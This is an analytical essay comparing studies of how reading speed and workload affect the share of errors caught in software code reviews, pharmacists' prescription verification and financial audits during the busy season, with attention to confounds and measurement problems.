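Unlike proofreading, software inspection has records of reading speed. Since the 1970s, many teams have logged how many lines of code reviewers cover per hour and how many defects they find. One reason is that careful reading takes a lot of time. According to *Inspection rate*, a University of Washington lecture slide, inspecting 500 program statements can take 40 person-hours, and a million lines about 40 person-years.

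That estimate is for a formal inspection, a procedure that Michael Fagan described at IBM in 1976. NASA's *Software Formal Inspections Standard* (2013) divides it into planning, overview, preparation, meeting, rework and follow-up. A moderator organises the work, and inspectors study the code alone before meeting to review it. The code's author then corrects the defects, and the moderator or a colleague checks the corrections. Paulk's doctoral dissertation, *An Empirical Study of Process Discipline and Software Quality* (2005), gives a typical set of rules. Inspectors should prepare at about 100 lines an hour and never exceed 200. The meeting should cover about 125 lines an hour, never more than 250, and end within two hours.

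The expense can pay off, because defects cost more to fix later. In *An Analysis of Defect Densities Found During Software Inspections*, Kelly, Sherif and Hops (1990) studied inspections at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Fixing a defect took half an hour after an inspection, but 5 to 17 hours during formal testing. Reading speed also helps managers interpret a short list of defects. NASA tells its engineers that an inspection done with very little effort is unlikely to have found most of the defects.

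### The share of defects found at different speeds

*The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) uses data from a training course called the Personal Software Process. Programmers on the course write up to ten small programs and record their time, the size of each program and every defect. They also note the stages at which they introduced and removed each defect. Researchers can calculate the share of defects a review caught once the compiler and the tests have exposed the ones it missed.

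Kemerer and Paulk analyzed two data sets, covering 371 and 246 programs. They used regression to separate the effect of review speed from the programmer's ability and other influences. They also used mixed models, which account for likely similarities among programs by the same person. Programmers who reviewed at 200 lines an hour or less removed nearly two-thirds of the defects in their designs and more than half of those in their code.

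Paulk's dissertation gives more detail from the same course, with separate results for two programming languages, C and C++.

| | Defects removed, faster than 200 lines an hour | Defects removed, 200 or slower |
|---|---|---|
| Code reviews, C | 42% | 52% |
| Code reviews, C++ | 44% | 53% |
| Design reviews, C | 48% | 67% |
| Design reviews, C++ | 50% | 57% |

The difference for C++ designs could be due to chance, but the other three are statistically significant. Paulk found no speed at which performance changed sharply, and 200 lines an hour looks like a threshold in the table only because the reviews are divided there. Paulk suggested setting the limit for each person or by weighing costs against benefits.

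Paulk's regressions for code reviews give a rough half-detection throughput, the speed at which reviewers find half the defects. With t as the number of minutes per line, the share of defects removed was 36% + 37t for C and 40% + 23t for C++. This share reaches 50% at about 150 lines an hour for C and 140 for C++. When Paulk left out reviews at extreme speeds, the figure was about 180 for both languages.

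These figures are much less certain than they look. Speed alone explained only 3% to 5% of the variation in the share of defects removed, partly because many reviews caught either all of the defects or none. The lines also imply that someone reading infinitely fast would catch more than a third of the defects, so they can't reliably predict the results of very fast reviews.

After controlling for ability, program size and coding time, Paulk found that each extra hour of review per 1,000 lines was associated with an increase in defect detection of about 3 percentage points for C and 2 for C++. Slowing from 200 to 100 lines an hour adds five hours per 1,000 lines, which would correspond to an increase of roughly 15 points for C and 10 for C++.

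Unlike in ordinary code review, programmers in the course checked their own work before compiling it, so their defects included slips that a compiler would have caught. The totals omit defects that nobody had found by the end of testing, which makes the shares too high. Paulk measured ability by the defects that reached testing in each person's first three programs. This measure reflects skill in writing code but does not capture patience in reviewing, which may make a programmer both slower and better at it.

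Paulk also had records of 162 team inspections from a project maintaining highly reliable software. Teams that exceeded 250 lines an hour removed 72% of the defects, compared with 61% for teams that kept to the limit, though the difference was not statistically significant. He suggests that the project's many other quality controls made up for weaknesses in any one of them. Those controls could explain why few defects reached customers, but not why the fast inspections removed such a large share of the defects. The teams may have gone faster through code that was easy to check.

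### The Cisco study

Smart Bear Software, which sells a code-review tool, published a much larger study with higher speed limits and summarized it in AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*. Over ten months ending in 2006, 50 developers at Cisco Systems did 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines of code. The company's founder, Jason Cohen, told the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's that they used Smart Bear's tool. The developers held no inspection meetings, and the tool recorded the lines, hours and defects. Smart Bear therefore had a commercial interest in showing that this kind of review works.

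The company recommends reviewing 200 lines at a time, and never more than 400, at no more than 300 to 500 lines an hour. Reviewers found far fewer defects per line when a review exceeded 200 lines. In 87% of the reviews faster than 450 lines an hour, they found fewer defects per line than average. That percentage is hard to interpret on its own, because if reviewers find many defects in a few reviews and hardly any in most, most reviews will be below average at any speed.

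The totals imply an average of 1,280 lines per review, more than three times the recommended maximum. Either developers often ignored the limit or some reviews were very large. Large changes can contain copied or routine code with few defects, so a low defect count does not prove that the reviewer missed more of them.

Smart Bear Software's *Best Practices for Peer Code Review* defines defect density as the number of defects found in a given amount of code, "not how many there are". The Cisco results therefore contain no miss rate. Reviewers found almost no defects when code authors added explanatory notes before a review, and the company could not tell from the defect counts whether the authors had corrected their own mistakes while writing the notes or the notes had stopped reviewers from thinking for themselves. Smart Bear read 300 of these reviews and favoured the first explanation, since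 reviewers often disputed the notes and looked beyond them.

Smart Bear also advises reviewers to stop after an hour, and derives this partly from its other two limits, 400 lines per review and 400 lines an hour. But reading 400 lines at that speed or slower takes at least an hour, so these limits don't justify stopping by then. The company's better argument is that concentration declines after 60 to 90 minutes.

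### Pages per hour and preparation time

NASA's guidance gives inspection rates in pages because its engineers also inspect requirements, designs and test plans. JPL recommended covering at most 40 pages in a two-hour meeting. In Kelly and colleagues' sample of 203 inspections, teams that covered more pages in a meeting found fewer defects per page. Only 34 of the inspections were of code, and code had far fewer defects per page than requirements. If teams covered more pages when inspecting code, the type of document could explain part of the trend.

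Shull and Seaman (2008), in *Interim Report on Heuristics about Inspection Parameters*, tested NASA's recommended page rates on data from 81 projects. In inspections before 1995, teams within the recommended range found 15.6 defects on average, compared with 7.4 for teams outside it. From 1995 onwards the averages were 4.4 and 4.1, which is not a significant difference, although only 23 of the later inspections were within the range.

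An earlier analysis had found a benefit in the later data too, but it disappeared when Shull and Seaman corrected the figures for some NASA centres, which had recorded total person-hours as the length of the meeting. In the combined data, inspections that kept to the recommended page rate found more defects per page but fewer per hour of staff time. *Evaluating Heuristics for Planning Effective and Efficient Inspections*, a later analysis of NASA's inspections, supports raising the recommended page rate. It also concludes that planners may have to choose between finding more defects and spending less staff time on each one.

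Laitenberger, Leszak and colleagues (1999), in *Evaluating a Causal Model of Review Factors in an Industrial Setting*, studied preparation time instead of page rate. They analysed 340 reviews, 101 of them of code, at a Lucent Technologies site in Nuremberg, and estimated separately how total preparation time and the size of the work affected the number of defects found. With all variables on a logarithmic scale, an increase of one standard deviation in preparation time for code raised the number of defects found by 0.56 standard deviations when size was held constant. The equivalent standardised coefficient for size was only 0.13. The gains levelled off as preparation time increased.

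Preparation time also levelled off as the code got longer, so reviewers spent less time per line on large pieces. The median code review covered 1,450 lines, and the median time was eight person-hours. If the usual three reviewers split that time equally, each read about 540 lines an hour.

### Do slow reviews find more, or do finds slow reviews down?

Writing up a defect takes time, so finding defects can slow a review. Suppose two reviewers each read a 200-line change in half an hour. The first change has no defects, while the second has six, and its reviewer finds them all and spends five minutes describing each. The log shows the first review at 400 lines an hour with no defects found, and the second at 200 lines an hour with 30 defects per 1,000 lines. The slower review looks more effective, although both people read at the same speed and neither missed anything.

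In NASA's data, teams found an average of 23.6 defects in meetings that broke the two-hour limit, compared with 7.1 in shorter ones. They also found more defects per page in the longer meetings. The extra time may have revealed more defects, or the meetings may have overrun because the team had so many to discuss. Shull and Seaman calculated the page rate by dividing pages by meeting length, so a meeting that overran because of long discussions would also count as slow reading.

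The Lucent study does not settle whether preparation time affects the number of defects found or the reverse. Laitenberger and colleagues cite earlier researchers who had called for work on "the effect of defects found on preparation time", but their own model assumes that the effect runs only from preparation time to defects found.

Plotting defects per line against lines per hour creates another difficulty, because the number of lines appears in both. Suppose two half-hour reviews each find three defects, one in 100 lines and the other in 500. The first shows 30 defects per 1,000 lines at 200 lines an hour, and the second shows 6 per 1,000 at 1,000 lines an hour. The graph slopes steeply downwards, although both reviews took the same time and found the same number of defects. If the longer change was mostly routine code and contained only three defects, its reviewer missed nothing. Laitenberger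 and colleagues raise this objection to earlier research that used size on both sides of the equation, and avoided the problem by keeping size separate.

The studies differ in how far they deal with these other explanations:

| Study | Number of defects present | Reviewer's skill | Size of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kemerer and Paulk's training-course data | Known from later compiling and testing | Partly allowed for | Allowed for in Paulk's regressions |
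| Smart Bear's summary of the Cisco study | Unknown | No adjustment reported | Only defects per line |
| Shull and Seaman's NASA data | Unknown | No adjustment | Only defects per page |
| Laitenberger and colleagues' Lucent data | Unknown | No adjustment | Allowed for |

None of these studies separated reading time from time spent on the defects reviewers found. An experiment could do so by seeding code with errors, setting the reading speed and having reviewers write up defects only after they finish reading. Chip inspectors and radiologists missed more at higher speeds in experiments that set their pace, so part of the link between speed and missed defects in code review is probably causal. The training-course data give the best estimate of its size, but they come from people reviewing their own small programs at speeds they chose.

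### Seconds per line

Dividing 3,600 by the lines read per hour gives the average seconds spent on each line. The table also shows how long one person would need to inspect a 2,000-line change, which an AI coding tool can produce in minutes.

| Lines per hour | Seconds per line | Time for 2,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| 100, the usual advice for preparation | 36 | 20 hours |
| 200, the upper limit for preparation | 18 | 10 hours |
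| 450, from the Cisco study | 8 | 4 hours 27 minutes |
| 1,000 | 3.6 | 2 hours |

Under Smart Bear's limit of 400 lines per session, the change would need at least five sessions. At 200 lines an hour, each would take two hours, which is longer than the company recommends, so ten one-hour sessions would be more sensible. A formal inspection at the University of Washington's rate would take 160 person-hours, or four working weeks for one person. Someone who approves the whole change in 20 minutes spends an average of 0.6 seconds on each line.

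At 1,000 lines an hour, a reviewer could read every line of code and still have no time to work out what the code does or notice that a necessary check is missing. That rate allows 3.6 seconds a line. The people looking for wrong words in Schotter and colleagues' proofreading experiment read 226 words a minute, or nearly 14 words in 3.6 seconds, and many lines of code are shorter than that. AgileConnection's article therefore overstates the case when it suggests that a reviewer going faster than 1,000 lines an hour probably isn't looking at the code at all.

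At 200 lines an hour, a reviewer can still spend more time on difficult lines than on easy ones, but even ten hours on the 2,000-line change may not be enough. The programmers on the training course who kept to 200 lines an hour missed nearly half of the defects.

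## Pharmacists verifying prescriptions

Pharmacists who verify prescriptions check other people's work, as code reviewers do, but in much smaller pieces. One review may take seconds, and the patient may take the medicine the same day. Several studies have compared pharmacists' workloads with their errors, but few measured the share of errors they missed.

### Orders and bottles

In a hospital, a doctor usually enters an order into a computer and a pharmacist reviews it before the patient gets the medicine. According to *Closed-Loop Medication Management with an Electronic Health Record System*, the pharmacist considers the patient's age, sex, weight, kidney function, allergies and other medicines. The pharmacist also checks the dose, how often and for how long the patient will take it, and the route, such as by mouth or by injection. Officials who inspect US hospitals expect a pharmacist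 to review nearly every order in advance, except in emergencies where waiting could harm the patient.

Retail pharmacists also have to check the filled bottle. In focus groups for *Designing Human-Centered AI to Prevent Medication Dispensing Errors*, pharmacists described opening the bottle, rereading the label, checking the product code and comparing the pills with a reference picture. This resembles factory inspection because a wrong pill is visible. Reviewing the order depends more on knowledge, such as whether the patient's kidneys can handle a normal dose.

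In screen recordings at an academic medical centre, pharmacists spent an average of 8 seconds reviewing simple orders, 24 seconds on moderately complex ones and 19 seconds on the most complex. Each group had only 30 orders, and the differences between groups were not statistically significant in the main analysis. Times also varied widely within each group, with standard deviations of 14 to 23 seconds, so pharmacists probably approved many orders almost immediately and spent much longer on a few.

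The number of orders verified in a shift is therefore a poor guide to the time spent on each review. A pharmacist who verifies 400 orders in eight hours has an average of 72 seconds for each. But at 17 seconds per order, the average across the three groups, the reviews would take less than two hours. If the number of orders doubled, the pharmacist could review each one faster, or keep the same speed and spend less time on other work, such as answering nurses' questions.

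### Errors per shift and errors per order

Researchers at a large hospital in Houston, Texas, compared workload with reported errors over a year in which 50 pharmacists verified 1,887,751 orders. According to the trade magazine Pharmacy Times, they found 2.58 errors per 100 shifts when pharmacists verified 100 to 200 orders per shift, 8.44 at 201 to 400 orders and 11.11 above 400. Staff reported 92 errors in all, or 4.87 per 100,000 orders.

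These figures seem inconsistent. If shifts in the lowest band had at most 200 orders each, 100 shifts had at most 20,000 orders, so 2.58 errors per 100 shifts is at least 13 per 100,000 orders. The same calculation gives at least 21 per 100,000 for the middle band. The overall rate could be as low as 4.87 per 100,000 only if some pharmacists verified more than 2,000 orders in a shift.

The likely explanation is that "shift" means a shift of the whole pharmacy, with several pharmacists on duty. *Evaluating Risk Factors to Commit Medication Errors in Hospital Pharmacy Operations* (Gorbach, 2013), a master's thesis on the same data, defines workload as the average number of orders per pharmacist per shift and treats the number of pharmacists on the shift as a separate factor. With three shifts a day, the year from July 2011 to June 2012 had 1,098 shifts. Ninety-two errors would then be 8.4 per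 100 shifts, which fits the published rates. For example, 4 errors in 155 quiet shifts, 53 in 628 moderately busy ones and 35 in 315 busy ones would reproduce all three rates and both totals.

However, more orders bring more errors even when the risk per order stays the same, so the rise in errors per shift does not show that busy pharmacists were less careful. The last column of the table shows the errors that a constant rate of 4.87 per 100,000 orders would produce, assuming five pharmacists on every shift and averages of 150, 300 and 450 orders per pharmacist.

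| Orders per pharmacist | Errors reported per 100 shifts | Errors expected per 100 shifts at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100–200 | 2.58 | 3.7 |
| 201–400 | 8.44 | 7.3 |
| More than 400 | 11.11 | 11.0 |

Under these assumptions, volume alone explains most of the increase, and the remaining differences could easily be chance. Other staffing levels would give a different answer: with six pharmacists on the quiet shifts and only four on the busy ones, errors per order would more than double between the lowest band and the highest. Gorbach reports that the increase with workload was statistically significant, but determining whether haste raised the risk per order would require the total number of orders in each band.

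The time of day may also matter. Error rates were highest on evening shifts and lowest on night shifts, and higher on weekdays than at weekends. These shifts may have differed in the types of orders and the number of interruptions as well as in workload.

All 92 errors in the study came from a voluntary reporting system, so they cannot support researcher Kevin Garey's statement to Pharmacy Times that the study showed "how remarkably safe" order verification was. By the published rates, about 71 of the errors reached patients without harming them, two caused harm and the other 19 were near misses. Shane, a pharmacist at Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles, and colleagues cite estimates of 8.8 to 14.7 prescribing errors per 100 hospital orders. At those rates, the Houston orders would have contained 166,000 to 277,000 errors, many of them minor. If pharmacists missed 1% of them, more than 1,600 would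 have got through.

### How many errors pharmacies catch

Observers who check prescriptions themselves can come closer to measuring how likely staff are to catch an error. Flynn, Dorris and colleagues (2002) sent observers to 50 US pharmacies, about half of them chain stores. The observers compared filled prescriptions with the doctors' written orders and noted mistakes that staff corrected before the medicine reached the customer. Among 5,784 prescriptions, they found 91 uncorrected errors and 74 that staff had caught.

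Mistakes occurred at some stage in 2.9% of the prescriptions. Staff detected 45% of those mistakes, leaving an escape rate of 1.6% of all prescriptions. The detection probability may have been higher, because some prescriptions were already waiting for collection when the observers arrived. The observers could count the errors left in those bottles but not those staff had already corrected. On the other hand, Flynn and colleagues suspected that the pharmacies that agreed to take part were unusually accurate, and people may have been more careful with someone watching.

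Detection rates differed widely with working conditions. Staff caught 55% of mistakes in pharmacies that kept each patient's prescriptions together in a bin, compared with 35% in pharmacies without bins. They caught 54% where the inspection area was brightly lit and 35% where it was dimmer. Pharmacies with bins and good lighting may also have been better run in other ways, but changes like these could improve accuracy without slowing anyone down.

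The final results of this project appeared in 2003. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority gives the main figure as 77 errors in 4,481 prescriptions, an accuracy of 98.3%. Pharmacy Times' *Prescription-Dispensing Accuracy* (2003) reports an error rate of one in 30 for new prescriptions. The most common errors were wrong label information and instructions, which suggests that many were made when staff typed in the prescription. The article also quotes the researchers as calling inspection "the weakest part of the prescription fulfillment process".

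The researchers estimated that US pharmacies made 3.3 million potentially important errors a year, based on a rate of 1,115 per million prescriptions. That rate amounts to only five errors in the sample of 4,481 prescriptions, so a 95% confidence interval for the national total is wide, from about 1 million to 8 million.

Measured error rates also depend heavily on the study's method. *Dispensing errors and counseling quality in 100 pharmacies* (Flynn, Barker and Berger, 2009) reports an error rate of 22% at chain pharmacies, more than ten times the rate found in the earlier study. Pharmacists are unlikely to have become that much worse in a few years, so the two studies probably differed in which prescriptions they examined or what they counted as an error.

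Hannah Family, a researcher at the University of Bath, asked community pharmacists to check a set of filled prescriptions containing five planted errors. Two-thirds of them missed at least one, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Two thirds of pharmacists miss at least one of five dispensing errors*. Pharmacists can be likely to catch each error and still often miss one of the five. If every error was equally easy to find, a pharmacist with an 80% chance of catching each one would find all five only a third of the time.

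The 80% detection rate is well above the 45% in the US pharmacies, but errors are rare in ordinary work, so the prevalence effect would tend to lower detection there. Family made the same point, citing published data in which 3% of dispensed items had errors.

### Missed problems and workload

Few studies have varied the pace of pharmacists' checking. *Workload, Error Detection, and Experienced Stress in a Simulated Pharmacy Verification Task* (Reilley, Grasha and Schafer, 2002) tested 102 trained people, who checked either 72 or 120 orders in two hours, which allowed 100 or 60 seconds per order. Detection varied more at the higher workload. On the random-search curve, someone who missed 20% of errors at 100 seconds would miss 38% at 60 seconds. Real order checks may not follow that curve, since the screen recordings suggest that many reviews end long before 60 seconds.

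*Psychosocial Factors, Workload, and Human Error in a Simulated Pharmacy Dispensing Task* (Grasha and Schell, 2001) reports a similar experiment on filling prescriptions. Participants had 70 or 80 minutes to fill 42 orders, and the slower pace was associated with data-entry errors. The two paces differed by only 14 seconds per order, so the result is little evidence of how serious haste affects errors.

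The best field evidence that workload matters comes from dispensing records. *Pharmacist workload and pharmacy characteristics* (Malone, Abarca and colleagues, 2007) combined a survey of 672 US community pharmacies with claims records from the first three months of 2003. Each additional prescription per pharmacist per hour was associated with 3% higher odds of dispensing medicines that could interact harmfully. If the relationship held over a wider range, ten more prescriptions an hour would raise the odds by about a third.

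Unlike the Houston figures, this outcome is a rate, so it does not rise automatically when a pharmacy fills more prescriptions. It also does not depend on staff reporting their own mistakes. But doctors probably prescribed some of the combinations deliberately, knowing the risk and monitoring the patient. Busy pharmacies may also serve sicker people who take more medicines, which would produce more interactions even if pharmacists checked just as carefully.

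Software that warns of interactions did not solve the problem. Malone and colleagues found a higher risk in pharmacies whose software let staff adjust the sensitivity of the alerts and gave detailed information about interactions. Those pharmacies may have made the alerts less sensitive, or may have bought better software because their patients had more complicated prescriptions. *Evaluation of overridden drug utilization review (DUR) alerts in an ambulatory pharmacy* reports that 73 pharmacists overrode 93,010 alerts in the last three months of 2024, nearly 1,300 each. An override can be the right decision, but with so many, pharmacists have little time to think about each one.

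The results from Taiwan are mixed. Shao, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Workload of pharmacists and the performance of pharmacy services*, analysed monthly records from two large medical centres from 2012 to 2018. Pharmacists handled an average of 52 prescriptions per working day and filled them without technicians. For every 10,000 prescriptions, the researchers counted reported dispensing errors and suggestions to doctors about problems with prescriptions, using the suggestions as a sign of thorough review. The table shows how each rate changed with one more prescription per pharmacist per day.

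| | 2012–2015 | 2016–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| All suggestions to doctors | −3.3% | −2.2% |
| Suggestions about problems that software had flagged | −4.3% | −1.4% |
| Suggestions about problems that software had not flagged | −1.8% | −0.5% (not significant) |
| Reported dispensing errors | −3.3% | +0.9% |

Pharmacists made fewer suggestions in busier months, even about problems the computer had flagged. They may have missed more problems, or dealt with them without recording them, although the hospitals paid up to about $3.30 per recorded suggestion. The hospitals were also improving their software and hiring pharmacists during these years, so a gradual rise in suggestions as workload fell could have had several causes.

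The dispensing errors are harder to interpret. Being busier in 2012–2015 is unlikely to have made people more accurate, so they may have reported fewer of their mistakes. The later increase of 0.9% was barely significant. One of the two hospitals recorded 13 errors per 10,000 prescriptions and the other only 1, although they had the same reporting system and almost the same workload. Differences in how often people reported errors may also explain much of this gap.

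Other research also gives mixed results. The US AHRQ's *Mental demands of pediatric hospital pharmacy staff have varying effects* notes that earlier studies found no link between prescription volume and medication safety. In *The relationships among work stress, strain and self-reported errors*, UK pharmacists who felt they had a higher workload reported making more errors, but making an error could lead someone to remember the work as hectic.

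Evidence on whether interruptions lead to errors is mixed. In a study of 2,694 sets of prescriptions, summarised by the Center for Health Design, the error rate was 6.6% for sets with an interruption or distraction and 5.6% for the rest. That difference was not significant, perhaps because people recheck their work after an interruption and correct some of the mistakes it caused. Half-hours with more interruptions did have more errors, but busy periods may bring both. In Family's thesis, *The effects of mental workload on medicines safety* (2013), distractions made the task feel more demanding but did not change how many errors people detected.

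The time spent on a check is no better a guide than the number of checks. In *Effect of Pharmacy Student Peer Supervision*, Ammor, Masse and colleagues (2026) timed pharmacists at a French hospital as they checked student-compiled lists of new patients' medicines. Pharmacists made more corrections in longer checks (a correlation of 0.45), but correcting an error takes time and longer lists contain more errors. As with code reviews, the correlation cannot show how many more errors an extra minute would reveal.

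### Quotas and limits on volume

Many pharmacists believe they work too fast. The UConn School of Pharmacy cites a US survey released in 2022 in which nearly 75% of respondents said they did not have enough time to work safely. In a 2008 survey of 535 Nebraska pharmacists, 24% thought their workload harmed patient safety (Galt, Fuji and colleagues, 2019, *Health Information Technology Use and Patient Safety*). Only about a quarter of the state's pharmacists replied, and those with complaints may have been more likely to reply. Pharmacists in Family's research named targets and a lack of control over their work as sources of mental strain.

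Chain pharmacies have measured staff on how many prescriptions they fill and how quickly. In 2021 California passed a law that bars chains from setting quotas for the tasks of individual pharmacists and technicians. The US Department of Justice sued CVS in December 2024 and Walgreens in January 2025. It alleged that pharmacists dispensed opioids and other controlled drugs without proper checks because of performance targets and low staffing at CVS and pressure to fill prescriptions quickly at Walgreens. Walgreens agreed in April 2025 to pay up to $350 million without admitting liability. Both cases concern whether prescriptions were legitimate, so they provide no data on how speed affects dispensing errors.

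Banning quotas does not necessarily give pharmacists more time. A pharmacist who has to handle 300 prescriptions in a 12-hour day has an average of 2.4 minutes for each, with or without a quota. Checking will slow down only if the employer adds staff, customers wait longer or the pharmacist does less of something else.

Some countries instead limit how many prescriptions a pharmacist handles each day. Shao and colleagues report that Japanese law allows at most 40 per pharmacist, and that Taiwan's hospital accreditation rules set 40 inpatient or 70 outpatient prescriptions for medical centres. Over eight hours, a limit of 40 allows 12 minutes per prescription, and a limit of 70 allows just under seven. These times are not comparable with the 72 seconds per order in Houston, because the Taiwanese pharmacists also fill the prescriptions. A daily limit does not prevent a rush if half of the customers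 arrive in the last two hours.

AHRQ describes research that surveyed 48 pharmacists and 31 technicians. The researchers raise a different objection, arguing that limiting volume without considering how mentally demanding the work is could be expensive and fail to address the real problem. The screen recordings partly support this argument, since some orders took far longer to review than others and a limit that counts them all equally is crude. But the earlier failures to link volume with safety are weak evidence that volume is harmless, because studies that rely on reported errors can easily overlook a rise in missed errors.

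## Financial auditors in the busy season

Unlike pharmacists, auditors know months ahead which weeks will be their busiest. They check a company's financial statements for material misstatements, meaning errors or fraud large enough to affect an investor's decisions. A large company has too many transactions to check one by one, so auditors test samples, count stock, ask banks and customers to confirm balances, and judge estimates such as how many customers won't pay. They then give an opinion on whether the statements are sound.

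Much of this work has to wait until the financial year is over, and most companies end their year in December. Heo, Kwon and Tan report in *Auditors' Responses to Workload Imbalance and the Impact on Audit Quality* that over 65% of listed companies in the United States and over 90% of companies in continental Europe and Korea do so. Auditors call the resulting rush, from January to March, the busy season. In the Korean data, auditors were doing year-end fieldwork at one company on 2 January 2015, 425 companies on 11 February and two on 27 March.

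Auditors handle some of the extra work by taking longer. López and Pitman (2013), in *Auditor workload compression and busy season portfolio changes*, cite earlier research in which busy-season companies received their audit reports an average of 17 days later than other companies. Deadlines limit this delay.

### Signs of a missed misstatement

Companies usually correct the errors auditors find before publishing their accounts, so outsiders never hear of them. Outsiders learn of the errors auditors miss only if somebody discovers them later. Researchers therefore don't know how many errors were present or how many the auditors found, and they rely on indirect signs of poor audit quality.

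| Measure | Sign of a poor audit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal accruals | Profit depends on unusually large accounting adjustments | The adjustments may be justified |
| Narrowly met earnings targets | Profit is just above zero or just above a forecast | Some companies really do just reach the target |
| Later restatements | The company corrects accounts it has already published | Errors that nobody discovers don't count |
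| Inspection findings | A regulator finds that the auditors gathered too little evidence | The accounts may still be correct |

Accruals are the differences between a company's profit and the cash it receives and pays. If a company delivers goods in December and gets the money in February, the sale counts towards December's profit. Researchers estimate a normal level of accruals from the company's sales, assets and performance, and call the rest abnormal. Large abnormal accruals suggest that managers stretched the accounting rules and the auditors let them. Managers can do this without breaking the rules, so abnormal accruals may include no errors.

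Restatements come closer to counting defects that escaped the check. The share of audits followed by a correction is

prevalence × miss rate × chance of later discovery

A higher restatement rate for audits done in the busy season may mean that auditors miss more misstatements, or that the accounts they receive contain more of them. In a hypothetical example, 40% of companies give their auditors accounts with a misstatement, the auditors miss half of these, and half of the missed ones come to light, so 10% of companies issue a correction. If the figure is 15% in the busy season, auditors could be missing 75% of the misstatements instead of 50%, or they could still be missing 50% while 60% of companies have misstatements instead of 40%.

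The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US listed companies, runs inspections that resemble independent re-checking. *Does Audit Partner Workload Compression Affect Audit Quality?* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2020) describes its 2011 inspections, which covered 213 firms and parts of about 820 audits. The inspectors found that firms might not be carrying out their internal second reviews properly. One reason they gave, based on informed opinion rather than a measured effect, was that senior partners spent too little time on these reviews.

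### Workload compression

López and Peters (2012), in *The Effect of Workload Compression on Audit Quality*, compared companies whose financial year ends in December with other companies, using 8,384 company-years from 2006 to 2009. They also measured workload compression, the extent to which an audit office's clients share the same year-end. For each client, they calculated the share of the local office's annual fees that came from all clients with the same year-end month. If an office earns $7 million of its $10 million in annual fees from December clients, each of those clients has a compression of 70%.

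Companies with December year-ends had larger abnormal accruals and were more likely to meet or beat certain earnings targets. Both differences were greater where auditors' workloads were more compressed. A student thesis by Lu Tran Diem (2016), *The effect of auditors' workload pressure and compression on audit quality*, also found larger abnormal accruals at companies with December year-ends, using 6,500 observations from 2010 to 2013.

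Workload compression does not measure how many auditors are available. An office with 40 auditors and one with 60 could both earn 70% of their fees from December clients. López and Pitman, who used a similar ratio, warn against reading it as a measure of spare capacity. Fees depend on competition and on what clients are willing to pay, as well as on the hours an audit takes.

Companies with December year-ends may also differ from other companies in ways that affect their accounts. Regulators set the year-end in some industries, and many retailers close their books in January, after the holiday sales. If December year-ends are common in industries whose assets are hard to value, December companies will have larger abnormal accruals even if their auditors aren't rushed. The link with compression makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because an office with many December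 clients may be in a city where one industry dominates.

### Comparisons among December companies

Heo and colleagues avoided this problem because all 1,016 Korean companies in their sample had a December year-end. They counted a date as busy for an audit firm if the firm had fieldwork under way at more than 20% of its clients. This busy season typically lasted about three weeks. They compared audits that had at least 70% of their fieldwork in those weeks to all the others.

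| | Busy weeks | Other weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Audits | 671 | 345 |
| Average days of fieldwork | 7.1 | 8.3 |
| Average hours worked after year-end | 484 | 510 |
| Companies with a corrected misstatement | 14.8% | 10.1% |

The raw figures correspond to 55% higher odds of a misstatement in the busy weeks. After Heo and colleagues adjusted for company size, debt, profitability and other characteristics, the odds were 19% higher. That would raise a 10.1% chance of a misstatement to about 11.8%. Abnormal accruals were 16% larger.

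When Heo and colleagues counted only material errors, they found no significant difference. Only 91 companies had corrected such an error, so the study could easily have missed a real effect. The data also fit the possibility that busy auditors protect the most important parts of an audit and cut back where a mistake would do little harm.

Less time per audit is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because auditors in the busy weeks worked only about 5% fewer hours after year-end. On the random-search curve, a checker who misses half the defects would miss about 52% with 5% less time. Tiredness is another possible cause. Heo and colleagues estimate that auditors above the junior grade worked 12.4 hours a day during busy-season fieldwork. That estimate is probably too high, because it includes hours worked after fieldwork ended. The same calculation gives 11.5 hours a day in the other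 weeks.

After allowing for differences between clients, Heo and colleagues also found that firms used fewer hours from these more experienced auditors in the busy weeks. The decline in quality was smaller where these auditors and the junior staff did a larger share of the year-end work, but partners' time made no such difference. *The Economics of Audit Production*, a paper on the PCAOB's website, also links more effective audits to time from experienced team members, but not to time from the lead partner. Partners review the evidence others have collected and may not notice if some is missing.

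Firms could also do some of the checking before year-end. Audit quality fell less where they had done more early checking, but they did not generally do more of it for their busy-season clients.

The Korean study has its own weakness, because nobody assigned companies to weeks at random. A company with disorganised accounts may not be ready when its auditors have time, and it may also have more errors. Heo and colleagues found that the two groups were similar on nearly everything they measured, but they did not directly measure how ready the accounts were.

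China's listed companies all end their financial year on 31 December, and audit partners have to sign their reports, so Chen and colleagues could measure the workload of individual partners. They did this by adding up the audit fees from all of a senior partner's clients. Clients of busier partners were more likely to report small profits, a sign that some may have adjusted their accounts to avoid a loss. Busier partners also took longer to release their reports and were less likely to qualify their opinions or add warnings to them.

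However, they were no more likely to receive sanctions, and Chen and colleagues conclude that a heavy workload only "mildly impairs" the quality of accruals. Total fees are again an imperfect measure of workload, since a partner with one huge client may earn as much as a colleague with ten small ones.

### Hours actually worked

Audit firms record their employees' hours, which would be a better measure of workload than fees, but researchers rarely see these records. *How do team workloads and team staffing affect the audit?* (Christensen, Newton and Wilkins, 2021) uses internal data on US audits from one of the largest global firms. The study linked long hours and high staff turnover to problems with audit quality, according to Florida State University's *Managing employee turnover, workload at auditing firms key to maintaining quality* (2021).

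Long hours can also result from problems in an audit, just as finding defects can slow a code review. A team that discovers a suspicious transaction may work late for a week to investigate it. The effects of overwork are easier to test in a team that works long hours on a routine audit because two colleagues have resigned.

### Auditors' opinions about their workload

Persellin, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Auditor Perceptions of Audit Workloads, Audit Quality, and Job Satisfaction*, surveyed 776 current and former auditors. The auditors reported working an average of 65 hours a week in the busy season and about 80 in their longest week, but on average they thought that quality began to fall at around 60 hours.

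Some respondents described shortcuts. One junior auditor's team had trouble getting documents for the transactions in its sample, so it drew another sample, hoping to get documents faster. That defeats the purpose of sampling, because transactions with missing documents may be the ones with errors. A more experienced auditor recalled that, towards the end of an audit, people stopped asking whether something was right and instead looked for a way to document that it was.

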